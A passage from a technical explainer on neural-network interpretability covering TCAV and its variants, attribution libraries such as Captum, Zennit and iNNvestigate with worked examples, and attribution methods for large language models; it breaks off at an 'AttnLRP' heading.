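The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stops falling. The cause is pictures with a sensitivity near zero, where a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign. In the zebra example, changing the CAV from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6) changes the third picture's sensitivity from 0.2 to −0.2, and the score drops from 0.75 to 0.5. Yet the two CAVs are very similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.96. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

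Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random examples among several CAVs and averaging their scores, as Kim and colleagues did. With s runs, the variance falls as 1/s. For uses that need the CAV itself, such as steering a model's behaviour, they recommend putting all the examples into one CAV.

Schnoor and colleagues question splitting the examples among several CAVs, because a CAV made from fewer examples is noisier. If a picture's true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero when all the examples go into one CAV, the computed sensitivity is positive about 98% of the time. With five CAVs made from a fifth of the examples each, the standard error is √5 times as large, and each CAV gives a positive sensitivity about 81% of the time. Averaging over the five CAVs makes the score more stable but pulls it toward 0.5.

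Their alternative, α-TCAV, uses all the examples for one CAV and replaces the yes-or-no count with a graded one. It divides each sensitivity by τ, its standard error due to the choice of examples, and converts the result into a number between 0 and 1:

score = average of Φ(S(x)/τ(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is ½ at zero and approaches 0 for large negative values and 1 for large positive ones. Under their assumptions, each term is the probability that the picture's true sensitivity is positive.

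If each entry of the CAV (0.6, 0.8) has an independent standard error of 0.5, the four zebra pictures get 0.88, 0.95, 0.61 and 0.12, and the score is their average, 0.64. The third picture now counts as 0.61 instead of 1. The fourth picture's sensitivity of −2.4 is four times the size of the first's 0.6, but its larger gradient makes its standard error four times as large too, so its value is as far below 0.5 as the first's is above it. This version of α-TCAV therefore reflects how certain the signs of the sensitivities are, and a user who wants to know how much the concept matters needs a different measure.

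On a dataset of bird photographs, ordinary TCAV with a single CAV was consistently the most variable method Schnoor and colleagues tested. Smoothing hardly changed the ranking of the concepts, so its main benefit is a less misleading score for borderline cases.

### A separable concept may be one the network ignores

If the classifier in step 3 does well on pictures it wasn't trained on, the layer contains information about the concept. Kim and colleagues use the classifier's accuracy to estimate where a network learns each concept. They found that colours were easy to separate in every layer, while objects and people became easier to separate in later ones. But the network may not use that information to predict the class being tested, so TCAV also needs the gradients.

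Even with the gradients, TCAV can give the wrong answer if the CAV points in the wrong direction. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea behind PatternNet to CAVs. Suppose again that x1 contains a signal plus noise and x2 contains only the same noise, and that the signal is the concept. The classifier separates the examples best by computing x1 − x2, which makes the CAV about (0.71, −0.71). If a class's logit does not depend on x1 and falls as x2 rises, with a gradient of (0, −1), the sensitivity is 0.71 for every picture and the TCAV score is 1, even though x2 does not contain the concept.

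Pahde and colleagues propose a pattern-CAV, which for a concept that is either present or absent is the average activations of the concept examples minus the average activations of the others. In this example it is (1, 0), apart from sampling error, and the sensitivity is correctly zero. They tested it on concepts they could add to or remove from the data, such as a timestamp printed on pictures of skin lesions, which let them estimate each concept's true direction. On all three of their controlled datasets, the pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction than the usual CAV in every convolutional layer of VGG16. The usual CAV was better at separating the examples, so high accuracy is a poor reason to trust a CAV's direction.

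A concept may also be too complex to be part of an explanation. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, trained simple classifiers on a standard network's features and found that concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. For example, a related concept-based method explained "bathroom" by "toilet", "shower" and three other concepts, all harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This casts doubt on what TCAV users tend to assume, that a network recognises a bed first and then uses it to recognise a bedroom. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

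### Layers, related concepts and positions

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways a CAV's label can be misleading. The researchers used ImageNet and Elements, an artificial dataset of coloured and textured shapes in which they controlled what each class depended on.

CAVs for the same concept in different layers are not equivalent. Suppose a CAV adds 1 to a unit's total just before a ReLU. If the total was −2, the ReLU's output doesn't change, but if it was 2, the output rises by 1. No single vector after the ReLU can reproduce both effects. In one Elements network, the influence of "cross" on a class was positive when measured at one layer and negative at the next, although every layer separated shapes with over 93% accuracy.

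To measure how often layers disagree about the direction of a concept's influence, Nicolson and colleagues scored each pair of concept and class from 0 (the layers were evenly divided) to 1 (they all agreed). The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. If the layers disagree, TCAV may give no clear answer.

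A CAV can also partly encode a related concept. In one version of Elements, triangles were the only shapes that could be red. The class "striped triangles" didn't depend on colour, and the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably didn't use colour. But "red" still had a high TCAV score, because its CAV partly pointed toward "triangle".

In the two-unit example, suppose the first unit responds to triangles, the second responds to red, and the CAV for "red" is (0.6, 0.8). A class that depends only on triangles has a gradient of (1, 0), so its sensitivity to "red" is 0.6 for every picture and its TCAV score for "red" is 1. Nicolson and colleagues found that their CAV for "red" contained "not blue" and "not green", since a shape can have only one colour. They recommend comparing the CAVs of related concepts before trusting the scores.

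Position matters because a CAV has separate entries for each location in a convolutional layer. If the example pictures all have stripes on the left, the CAV may mean "stripes on the left". To check this, Nicolson and colleagues map the size of the CAV's entries at each location. The effect can also be used to test whether a network takes position into account. The network they tested did so for the class "striped triangles on the left", where CAVs made from examples with stripes on the left scored high, while those made from examples with stripes on the right often did no better than random directions.

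### The examples decide what the concept means

Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same network to make two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. The CAVs separated the examples well, but the two CAVs for a concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, and for "rock" the similarity was slightly negative. The collections differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of the ADE20k photographs. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing examples that resemble the network's training data.

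Dissimilar CAVs can produce the same score. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but both give a positive sensitivity if the gradient is (1, 1). Some of the dissimilarity between CAVs may also be noise from training the classifiers. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that CAVs trained with the same concept pictures but different random pictures had average similarities of only 0.22 to 0.45, depending on the network.

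The choice of contrast pictures also matters. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanoma and made CAVs for features that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks. With random skin pictures for contrast, the CAV classifiers were only 50–65% accurate, hardly better than guessing. With pictures labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to 60–75%, but the CAVs for opposite features, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, often resembled each other more than they resembled any other CAV. They concluded that neither set of contrast pictures could produce meaningful TCAV scores.

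Yet the scores had looked convincing, because irregular features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers. Agreement with medical knowledge was also the main evidence for TCAV in the retinopathy case, but the melanoma case shows that such agreement proves little without separate checks on the CAVs.

### Faster CAVs

Training hundreds of classifiers is slow in large networks. FastCAV, by Schmalwasser and colleagues, skips the training and takes the average activations of the concept examples minus the average of all the examples, scaled to length 1. This direction is the same as the pattern-CAV's, because subtracting the overall average instead of the random pictures' average changes only the length. They compared FastCAV with support vector machines (SVMs), the usual linear classifiers:

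| Network | Seconds per CAV, FastCAV / SVM | Accuracy, FastCAV / SVM | Similarity between runs, FastCAV / SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.4 / 44.7 | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.34 |
| ResNet50 | 1.1 / 135.4 | 0.89 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.40 |
| ConvNeXt-XXL | 5.5 / 269.6 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.83 / 0.45 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.1 / 50.5 | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.41 |
| EVA-02-L/14 | 6.1 / 301.6 | 0.89 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.22 |

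FastCAV is much faster, with almost no loss of accuracy. It is also more consistent between runs, but the runs differed only in their random pictures, so these figures don't measure how much the result depends on the concept pictures. Schmalwasser and colleagues recommend at least 60 concept pictures, twice as many as Kim and colleagues sometimes used.

The speed makes new uses practical. Schmalwasser and colleagues computed CAVs for textures after every epoch (one pass through the training data) while training a ResNet50. The accuracy of both the CAVs and the network jumped when the researchers reduced the learning rate.

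But averages don't solve the labelling problem. Both FastCAV and the SVMs gave "striped" a high score for ladybirds in GoogleNet's later layers. Schmalwasser and colleagues suspect that blades of grass in the pictures are the cause.

### Concepts in a single picture

TCAV gives one score for a class, so it can't explain why a network misclassified a particular picture. Visual-TCAV, by De Santis and colleagues, explains individual predictions of convolutional networks. It computes a CAV from averages, then averages the CAV's entries over all positions to get one weight per feature map. It uses these weights to combine a picture's feature maps, as Grad-CAM does with gradient-based weights, into a map of where the network detects the concept.

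Visual-TCAV measures how much the concept contributes to a class by applying Integrated Gradients to the layer's feature maps, with all zeros as the baseline. It keeps the positive attributions, gives more weight to those that match the concept in both feature map and location, and adds them up. Unlike the TCAV score, this total reflects the size of the effect, and integrating gradients along the path from the baseline deals with saturation.

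In one example, a network classified an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. In the experiment with tagged pictures, Visual-TCAV's results followed the networks' accuracy much better than TCAV's did. They also showed, unexpectedly, that the network trained with tags on every picture gave almost no weight to the zebras' "Z" tag and classified anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra.

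The contributions of different concepts don't add up to the whole prediction, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap. A user therefore can't sum the contributions to check whether the list is missing an important concept.

### Finding concepts automatically

TCAV can test only concepts that someone thinks of. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE) searches for new ones in the pictures of a class. It cuts the pictures into segments of several sizes, groups similar segments, discards poor groups and ranks the rest by TCAV score. For the class "lionfish", Schmalwasser and colleagues found that ACE picked out stripes with both FastCAV and SVMs, with TCAV scores of 0.78 and 0.73 respectively. CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization) is another automatic method. According to De Santis and colleagues, such methods generally crop patches from a class's pictures, run them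 through the network and group their activations.

These methods save the user from collecting examples, but a person still has to decide what each group of patches has in common. The methods may also miss concepts that matter to the network, which De Santis and colleagues give as a reason for letting users define their own.

*ConEx* (2026) combines automatic concept discovery with concept maps for individual images. It finds concepts for each class and computes each concept's CAV as a difference between averages, contrasting the concept with image regions that contain other concepts. Its CAVs therefore resemble relative CAVs, and the meaning of each one depends on which other concepts the search found.

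## What do the software libraries offer, and what does each need from the model?

Most people run these methods from a library instead of programming the formulas. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients are easy for a library to implement because TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main frameworks for building neural networks, already compute gradients. The library only has to choose the inputs and add up the results. LRP, DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation are harder to implement because they change the backward pass. To do this, a library can replace the framework's gradient functions, build a second network that runs backward, or attach extra code to each layer. Most of a library's restrictions depend on which approach it uses.

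### DeepExplain replaces the gradient functions

Ancona's DeepExplain implements epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule by modifying backpropagation. It replaces the function that TensorFlow uses to compute the slope of a ReLU or similar unit.

DeepExplain has to make this replacement while the program is building the model's graph. In TensorFlow 1, the graph is a complete plan of the calculation, which the program builds before running data through it in a "session". TensorFlow fixes each operation's gradient function when the program builds the graph, so if the model already exists, the user has to build it again inside DeepExplain's context, with the same weights.

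The design also ties the library to TensorFlow 1. DeepExplain's documentation lists "Tensorflow > 1.0" as the requirement, but its examples use `tf.Session`, which TensorFlow 2 dropped from its standard interface. The same page still lists PyTorch support as planned.

DeepExplain gives no error message for some mistakes. If the user passes in the whole output layer instead of one class's score, it returns an average map for all the classes. Calling the main function in a loop adds operations to the graph each time, so every call is slower than the last. A separate "explainer" object avoids this by building the operations once.

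Replacing the slopes of nonlinearities can't produce every LRP rule. The alpha-beta rule, for example, has to separate a layer's positive and negative contributions, which changing the slope doesn't do. DeepExplain therefore offers only the epsilon rule.

### iNNvestigate builds a network in reverse

Keras, a simpler interface to TensorFlow, describes a network as a set of connected layers. iNNvestigate reads this description and builds a second network that runs from the output to the input, with a backward step for each original layer. Each step can use its layer's weights and activations, so the library can offer many LRP rules, including alpha-beta, and choose a rule for each type of layer.

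This approach needs a graph to reverse. By default, TensorFlow 2 runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it (eager execution), without first building a complete graph. Alber and colleagues therefore tell users of iNNvestigate 2 to turn eager execution off. The setting applies to the whole program, so other code that relies on eager execution may stop working.

The library also lost some methods when it moved to TensorFlow 2. PatternNet is not available in version 2.0, and the current list of methods doesn't include PatternAttribution or DeepLIFT. Repeating an old PatternNet analysis requires version 1 of the library and an old version of TensorFlow.

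By default, iNNvestigate explains the output unit with the highest activation. It includes a function that removes the final softmax, so the explanation applies to a logit. One of its methods ignores the network and returns random noise, which is useful as a control.

### Captum and Zennit attach hooks

A PyTorch model consists of modules, objects that each represent a layer or a group of layers. A hook is a function that PyTorch calls when a particular module runs forward or backward, and it can read or replace the values passing through. Zennit, a PyTorch library that specialises in LRP, and Captum both attach hooks before computing an explanation and remove them afterward, so the user doesn't have to rebuild the model.

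However, a hook needs a module to attach to. PyTorch offers ReLU both as a module, `nn.ReLU`, and through function calls such as `F.relu(x)`. Both compute the same thing, but a function call gives the library nothing to hook. According to Zennit's *Getting started*, the library works only on models built entirely from modules, including the activation functions. Captum's *FAQ* lists the same restriction for DeepLIFT and Guided Backpropagation. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this restriction because it uses the ordinary backward pass.

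If the library's DeepLIFT implementation missed the ReLU in the three-input network, f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2), it would use the ReLU's ordinary slope at (1, 1, 1), which is 0, instead of the average slope of ½. The attributions would then be (0, 0, 0) instead of (½, ½, 0). Their sum would be 1 short of the change in output, so a completeness check would reveal the error.

Captum's DeepLIFT code now does more than the FAQ describes. It also intercepts many function calls, including ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, multiplication and matrix multiplication. Older versions may still have the restriction.

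The new code also corrects a flaw in the original method. For ReLU(x1 − 1)·ReLU(x2) at (2, 1), with baseline (0, 0), the DeepLIFT version that Ancona and colleagues tested gave each input 1, although the output had risen by only 1 in total. For a product of two varying numbers, Captum now calculates each number's effect with the other at its baseline value and at its actual value, then averages the two results. Here each ReLU output has an effect of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so each gets ½. Passing this credit back through the ReLUs gives the inputs attributions of ½ and ½, which sum to the change in output. Integrated Gradients still gives different attributions, ¾ and ¼. Captum supports only DeepLIFT's Rescale rule; according to its documentation, RevealCancel is planned for a later release.

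Reusing a module causes a different problem, because the hooks store values on the module and a later use can overwrite the values from an earlier one. Programmers often use one ReLU object at several points in a network, which is normally harmless because a ReLU has no weights. Captum's LRP has not accepted such models since version 0.6, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*. Creating a separate ReLU object for each point solves the problem.

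Two other kinds of model are out of reach for DeepLIFT in Captum:

- JIT models, which PyTorch has compiled in advance, don't support hooks.
- PyTorch's built-in LSTMs hide their internal sigmoid and tanh units, so users have to write their own version of the layer.

### Two ways to set up LRP

Both PyTorch libraries offer LRP, but they leave different decisions to the user. As of June 2025, Captum's LRP code had default rules for fully connected layers, two-dimensional convolutions, several kinds of pooling, two-dimensional batch normalisation and a special module for addition. It could also pass relevance through ReLU, tanh and dropout. Any other layer, such as a one-dimensional convolution or a sigmoid, raised an error unless the user assigned it a rule.

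Captum's LRP defaults to the epsilon rule for every layer that needs a rule. In a ReLU network, this amounts to multiplying the gradient by the input, so a user who doesn't choose any rules will learn little more than this much simpler method would show.

Captum's *LRP* code already multiplies the relevances by the output score, but its documentation page says that the relevances sum to 1 and tells users to do this multiplication themselves when comparing them with results from other software. For a class with a logit of 10, a user who follows these instructions would get values ten times too large.

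In Zennit, the user chooses a "composite", which assigns rules to layers. The EpsilonPlus composite uses the epsilon rule in fully connected layers and the z⁺ rule in convolutions. EpsilonGammaBox uses the gamma rule in convolutions and a special rule in the first layer, for which the user must supply the lowest and highest possible pixel values. These ready-made composites follow the common practice of using different rules at different depths.

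Zennit also has "canonizers", which temporarily rewrite parts of a model that the rules can't handle well. One folds batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer. Another handles the shortcut connections in ResNets, where a block's input skips over several layers and is added to their output. The user has to pick a canonizer that suits the network, so LRP in Zennit requires the user to know more about the architecture than Integrated Gradients does in any library.

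### The libraries side by side

TDHook, a newer PyTorch library, also uses hooks and adds tools for changing a model's activations and weights. Kim and colleagues have a separate package for TCAV.

| Library | Framework | Main explanation methods | What the user supplies | Main restrictions | Latest version found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepExplain | TensorFlow 1, Keras | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale), epsilon-LRP, occlusion, Shapley sampling | A session and a model built inside its context | No TensorFlow 2 or PyTorch; DeepLIFT unsuitable for LSTMs | None packaged; installs from GitHub |
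| iNNvestigate | TensorFlow 2, Keras | Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients, Deep Taylor, many LRP rules | A Keras model, with eager execution off | No PyTorch; no PatternNet in version 2 | 2.1.2 (September 2025) |
| Captum | PyTorch | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale), LRP, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, occlusion, Shapley values, TCAV | A model and a target output; for many methods, a baseline | Hook-based methods fail on JIT models; LRP rejects reused modules | 0.9.0 (July 2026) |
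| Zennit | PyTorch | LRP with many rules, gradients, SmoothGrad, occlusion | A model made only of modules; for LRP, a composite and sometimes a canonizer | Activation functions must be modules | 1.0.0 |
| TDHook | PyTorch | Gradients, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, LRP, CAVs | A PyTorch model | No occlusion | 0.1.2 |
| TCAV package | TensorFlow | TCAV | A session, a class, example sets and the layers to test | Code written around sessions | 0.2.2 |

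Each date is when that version was still the latest, not when it was released. Captum and Zennit are the safest choices for new PyTorch work. Zennit's developers describe it as under active development but mostly stable. DeepExplain is also described on its page as under active development, but it depends on TensorFlow 1, so it is hard to recommend for a new project.

The TCAV package looks old too. Its developers uploaded version 0.2.2 with Python 3.6, which has had no support since 2021. The example call by Kim and colleagues uses 2 random experiments, whereas their paper typically used 500. Two may be enough to check that the code works, but they are far too few for the significance test meant to rule out meaningless concepts. PyTorch users can run TCAV in Captum instead.

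None of the six libraries lists RISE. Petsiuk and colleagues released their own PyTorch code, and Xplique, a library mainly for TensorFlow, includes RISE along with the Sobol and HSIC methods. RISE is easy to program from scratch, since it only needs a function that takes an image and returns a score.

SHAP, a library for Shapley-style attributions, has two explainers for neural networks. DeepExplainer averages DeepLIFT's attributions over a set of baselines, and GradientExplainer uses the same idea as Expected Gradients. Both support TensorFlow and PyTorch. Captum has its own versions, DeepLiftShap and GradientShap, and its new rule for products copies DeepExplainer's.

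### One Captum call, worked by hand

Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* includes an example small enough to check by hand. The network has three inputs, three hidden units with ReLUs, and two outputs. The totals in the hidden units are

h1 = −4·x1 − 3·x2 − 2·x3

h2 = −x1 + x3

h3 = 2·x1 + 3·x2 + 4·x3

and the first output is

f = 1 − 3·ReLU(h1) − 2·ReLU(h2) − ReLU(h3)

The example creates an Integrated Gradients object for the model and calls

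`ig.attribute(input, baseline, target=0, return_convergence_delta=True)`

Here `target=0` selects the first output, and the baseline is all zeros. The call returns attributions of −0.5922, −1.5497 and −1.0067. DeepLIFT returns the same three numbers.

The input is random and the page doesn't print it, but the weights and attributions imply that it is about (0.296, 0.517, 0.252). The hidden totals are then −3.24, −0.04 and 3.15, so only the third unit is active. With the other two units off, the network reduces to

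f = 1 − 2·x1 − 3·x2 − 4·x3

Multiplying each weight by its input gives the attributions. For x1, for example, −2 × 0.296 = −0.592.

Integrated Gradients gives this answer because the hidden units have no biases and the baseline is zero, so the gradient stays at (−2, −3, −4) all along the line. In DeepLIFT, the third unit's total and its output both rise from 0 to 3.15, so its multiplier is 1. The outputs of the other two units stay at 0, so their multipliers are 0.

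Having only one active unit makes the arithmetic easier, but the methods can agree without it. The example's second input, about (0.689, 0.074, 0.867), activates two hidden units, and the methods still agree, giving 0, −0.2219 and −5.1991.

In the second case, x1 has an attribution of 0 because its effects through the two active units cancel. Raising x1 raises the output through h2 and lowers it by the same amount through h3. The page explains a zero attribution as no contribution from that feature, which could be misread here as x1 having no effect on either unit.

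### What the convergence delta reports

Captum also returns a convergence delta, which is the sum of the attributions minus the actual change in output. It measures the error in the completeness check. In the first case, the output falls from 1 at the baseline to −2.15, a change of −3.15. The attributions also sum to −3.15, with a delta of 0.0000002 for Integrated Gradients and 0 for DeepLIFT. The gradient is constant along the line from the baseline to the input, so the only possible error is rounding.

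Layer conductance, a version of Integrated Gradients that attributes the output to hidden units instead of inputs, has a larger delta. In the same example, it assigns −3.0856 to the third hidden unit, and the delta is 0.063, about 2% of the change in output.

A small delta doesn't guarantee a reliable result. The GradientShap example on the same page uses four noisy copies of each input and returns −0.154, −1.623 and −1.584 for the first input. The attribution for x1 is only about a quarter of the −0.592 from Integrated Gradients, and the sum is off by 0.21. Yet all four deltas for this input are smaller than 0.01 in magnitude. Captum apparently compares each noisy copy with that copy's own output, so the deltas don't measure how far the noise has moved the result. Four samples are too few here, but a user would notice this only by rerunning the method with more samples or another random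 seed.

For LRP, the delta is instead the output score minus the total relevance that reached the inputs, with no baseline. It can be large even when LRP works as intended, because biases and the ε term absorb relevance.

### What a Captum explanation costs

Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives the number of times each method has to run the model. For one input, the main options are:

| Method | Type of model | Runs | Baseline |
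|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Differentiable | 1 forward and backward | None |
| DeepLIFT | Differentiable, with supported nonlinearities | 1 forward and backward | One |
| Integrated Gradients | Differentiable | 1 forward and backward per step | One |
| GradientShap | Differentiable | 1 forward and backward per sample | Several |
| Feature ablation | Any | 1 forward per feature | Usually zeros |
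| Exact Shapley values | Any | 1 forward per feature, for every possible order of the features | Usually zeros |

The perturbation methods need only the model's outputs, so Captum can also use them to explain a decision tree or a model behind a remote service. But these methods are slow. Ten features can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so computing exact Shapley values would take about 36 million runs of the model. Captum also offers a version that uses a random sample of the orders.

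Memory often limits Integrated Gradients before running time does. Captum makes one copy of the input for each step and processes all the copies together, so 100 steps on a batch of 10 images means 1,000 images at once. Using fewer steps saves memory but makes the approximation worse. The `internal_batch_size` setting saves memory by processing the copies in smaller groups, which keeps the same precision but takes longer. For perturbation methods, Captum tests one change at a time by default, and a user with spare memory can speed this up by testing several together.

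Users also have to choose which output to explain. Captum explains a single number per example, so for a model with three class scores, the user has to choose a target class. For a model that returns a grid of scores, such as one class score for every pixel, it may make more sense to explain the sum of the scores in a region. The user can write a small function that runs the model and returns this sum, and pass that function to Captum in place of the model.

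### Captum's recent releases

Captum 0.4 added an implementation of LRP that Meta AI (2021) developed with the Technical University of Berlin. Version 0.6 added the error for reused modules and fixed a bug that could reorder the concepts in TCAV's output, which might have led users to mistake one concept's score for another's. Version 0.7 added tools for language models.

Version 0.8 added influence functions, which ask which training examples affected a prediction. They estimate how much the model's loss (its error) on a test example z would change if a training example x counted slightly less and the model were trained again. The score is

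∇L(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. For a model with a million weights, H has a trillion entries. Captum's `NaiveInfluenceFunction` builds the full matrix anyway, so it is suitable only for small models or a small subset of the weights. `ArnoldiInfluenceFunction` finds the matrix's most important directions, perhaps 50 of them, without ever building it. Both keep only these main directions, so the scores are approximate either way.

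Captum 0.9 requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later. Version 0.8 needed only Python 3.9 and PyTorch 1.10, according to gtsitsik's *Update Captum tutorial dependencies for Captum 0.8.0*, a proposed change to PyTorch's official tutorials. Version 0.9 also drops Captum Insights, an interactive tool for viewing attributions. Anyone who depends on Insights or an older PyTorch has to stay with version 0.8, and the proposal would pin the tutorial to that version for this reason. As of July 2026, 0.9.0 was the latest release.

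### TDHook and its benchmark

Captum explains one number at a time, which is awkward for models with several outputs. *TDHook* (Poupart, 2025) presents a library for such models. The library stores inputs, activations and attributions in TensorDicts (collections of named arrays), so a model can have any number of inputs and outputs. For example, it produced a separate gradient map of the board for each of a chess network's two outputs, one for choosing moves and one for estimating the chances of winning.

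The library can also combine methods. Another example uses a CAV for "striped" to direct LRP, so the map shows which pixels matter for the concept instead of the class. Poupart found that these maps were more faithful to the concept than maps from other methods, but they didn't clearly pick out a region of the image.

Poupart compared TDHook's speed and memory use with those of four other libraries by reimplementing the introductory task from each library's documentation in TDHook. The task was Integrated Gradients for Captum and LRP with the EpsilonPlus composite for Zennit. Researchers use the other two libraries, nnsight and TransformerLens, to inspect and change activations. The tests covered more than a hundred variations in settings such as model size and batch size, on both CPUs and a GPU.

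TDHook was up to twice as fast as Captum at Integrated Gradients with several target outputs. Poupart attributes Captum's slower speed to computing gradients one number at a time, and notes that it scales poorly with batch size. Captum does use memory efficiently, though. When installed, TDHook took up about half as much disk space as TransformerLens. It depends on only two other packages, and anyone with a PyTorch model already has one of them.

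Poupart wrote TDHook and chose the comparison. Using the other libraries' introductory tasks was a reasonable precaution. But "up to" describes the best case, and TDHook was built to explain several outputs together, so someone who wants to explain a single class score shouldn't expect the same gain. Poupart also says a table comparing the libraries' features was selected to show TDHook's strengths.

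Captum has more than 35 ready-made methods, TDHook more than 25 and Zennit more than 15, according to the same paper. Poupart recommends Captum for a wide choice of attribution methods on a model with one input and one output, and Zennit for many variants of LRP.

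## Do these tools work on large language models?

Most of these methods were built for models that take one input and return one score per class. A large language model (LLM) reads a prompt, computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. Attribution methods can still show which parts of a prompt raised the probability of a short output. But the user has to define the output first, some methods need new rules, and a long chain of reasoning is much harder to explain than a short answer.

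### Choosing the output and the features

Sarpong and Commey list several things a user could explain: one token's logit, the probability of a whole sequence, or whether the answer is correct. For a whole answer y to a prompt x, the usual choice is the log-probability, because it is a simple sum over the answer's tokens:

log P(y | x) = Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

The features can be tokens, words, sentences or whole documents. Tokens are often too small, because a model may split "spending" into "sp" and "ending", and neither piece means much alone.

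Captum's tools for language models let the user define which parts of a prompt to test and what to replace them with. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, demonstrate them with a prompt about a man named Dave, who lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. The prompt ends with "His personal interests include", and the model continues the sentence. The user writes the prompt as a template with five gaps and gives each gap its actual value and a replacement, which serves as the baseline: Dave or Sarah, Palm Coast or Seattle, FL or WA, lawyer or doctor, His or Her. Captum's `LLMAttribution` then fills the template with different combinations and records the log-probability of a chosen continuation, here "playing golf, hiking, and cooking."

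The template keeps the altered prompts realistic, whereas replacing only the token "Palm" would produce a city that doesn't exist in Florida. Replacing a whole feature can still create a mismatch, such as "Sarah … His" when only the name changes, so Captum also lets the user group features and replace them together.

Miglani and colleagues got these scores with Shapley value sampling:

| Feature | Golf | Hiking | Cooking |
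|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

If the scores are changes in log-probability, Captum's default, a score of 1.08 means "Palm Coast" makes golf almost three times as likely. Miglani and colleagues point out a possible gender bias, because "Dave" and "His" make golf more likely and cooking less likely.

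The scores depend heavily on which output the user explains. Palm Coast's scores for the three hobbies add up to only −0.07, so someone who explained the whole answer would conclude that the city hardly mattered. The scores for later words are also calculated with the earlier words already in place. Palm Coast has a negative score for "hiking" in a sentence that already mentions golf, which doesn't show that the model associates Palm Coast with disliking hiking.

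Another option is a contrastive target, the difference between the scores of two possible tokens. The explanation then covers why the model scored "he" above "she", for example, and leaves out whatever supports both equally.

### Inseq and Interpreto

Inseq is a library for attribution in text generation that takes many of its methods from Captum. In *Inseq*, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) explain that a generated text needs a matrix of attributions, with one entry for every pair of input and output tokens. Each generated token also becomes an input for the tokens after it. This takes a lot of computation. For example, explaining each token of a 200-token answer separately with Integrated Gradients, at 50 steps per token, takes 10,000 gradient evaluations.

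Sarti and colleagues used Inseq to study gender bias in a model that translates Turkish into English. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he", "she" or "it". The model translated a sentence of the form "O is a …" for 49 occupations and chose "she" only 5 times. When they contrasted "she" with "he", the difference in the gradient for the Turkish pronoun had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the US, while Integrated Gradients had no significant correlation. The strongest correlation, 0.44 in absolute value, came from the difference in the two pronouns' probabilities, which can be computed without an attribution method. In this study, the model's outputs were better evidence of bias than the attributions, though attributions can suggest which word the model relied on.

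Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreto*, present a newer library for transformers from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It has ten attribution methods and works for both classification and generation. It explains logits by default and scores whole words instead of tokens. Its main addition is a set of tools for discovering concepts:

1. Split the model at a layer and collect the activations for many texts.
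2. Learn recurring patterns in these activations.
3. Label each pattern, using the texts or words that activate it most, or another language model.
4. Estimate how much each pattern affects the output.

The library offers 15 ways to do the second step. Poché and colleagues plan to add CAVs later.

### Models that return only text

Many leading models are available only through a company's service, which gives no access to gradients. Captum's template method needs only outputs, but the service must report the log-probability of a continuation that the user chooses. If the service returns only text, the user needs a function that turns the text into a number, which Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) call a scalarizer in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. One such function measures how similar the new answer is to the original.

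They also reduce the number of queries by starting with large pieces of the input and then dividing only the important ones. For a document with 50 paragraphs of 10 sentences each, removing each sentence in turn takes 500 queries. Removing each paragraph in turn, and then each sentence in the three most important paragraphs, takes 80. This can miss an important sentence if its paragraph seemed unimportant, for example because another paragraph repeats the same fact.

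*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) checks such explanations by querying the model twice more, once with only the selected sentences and once with everything else. If the selection is good, the first answer should still support the original statement and the second should not.

### AttnLRP

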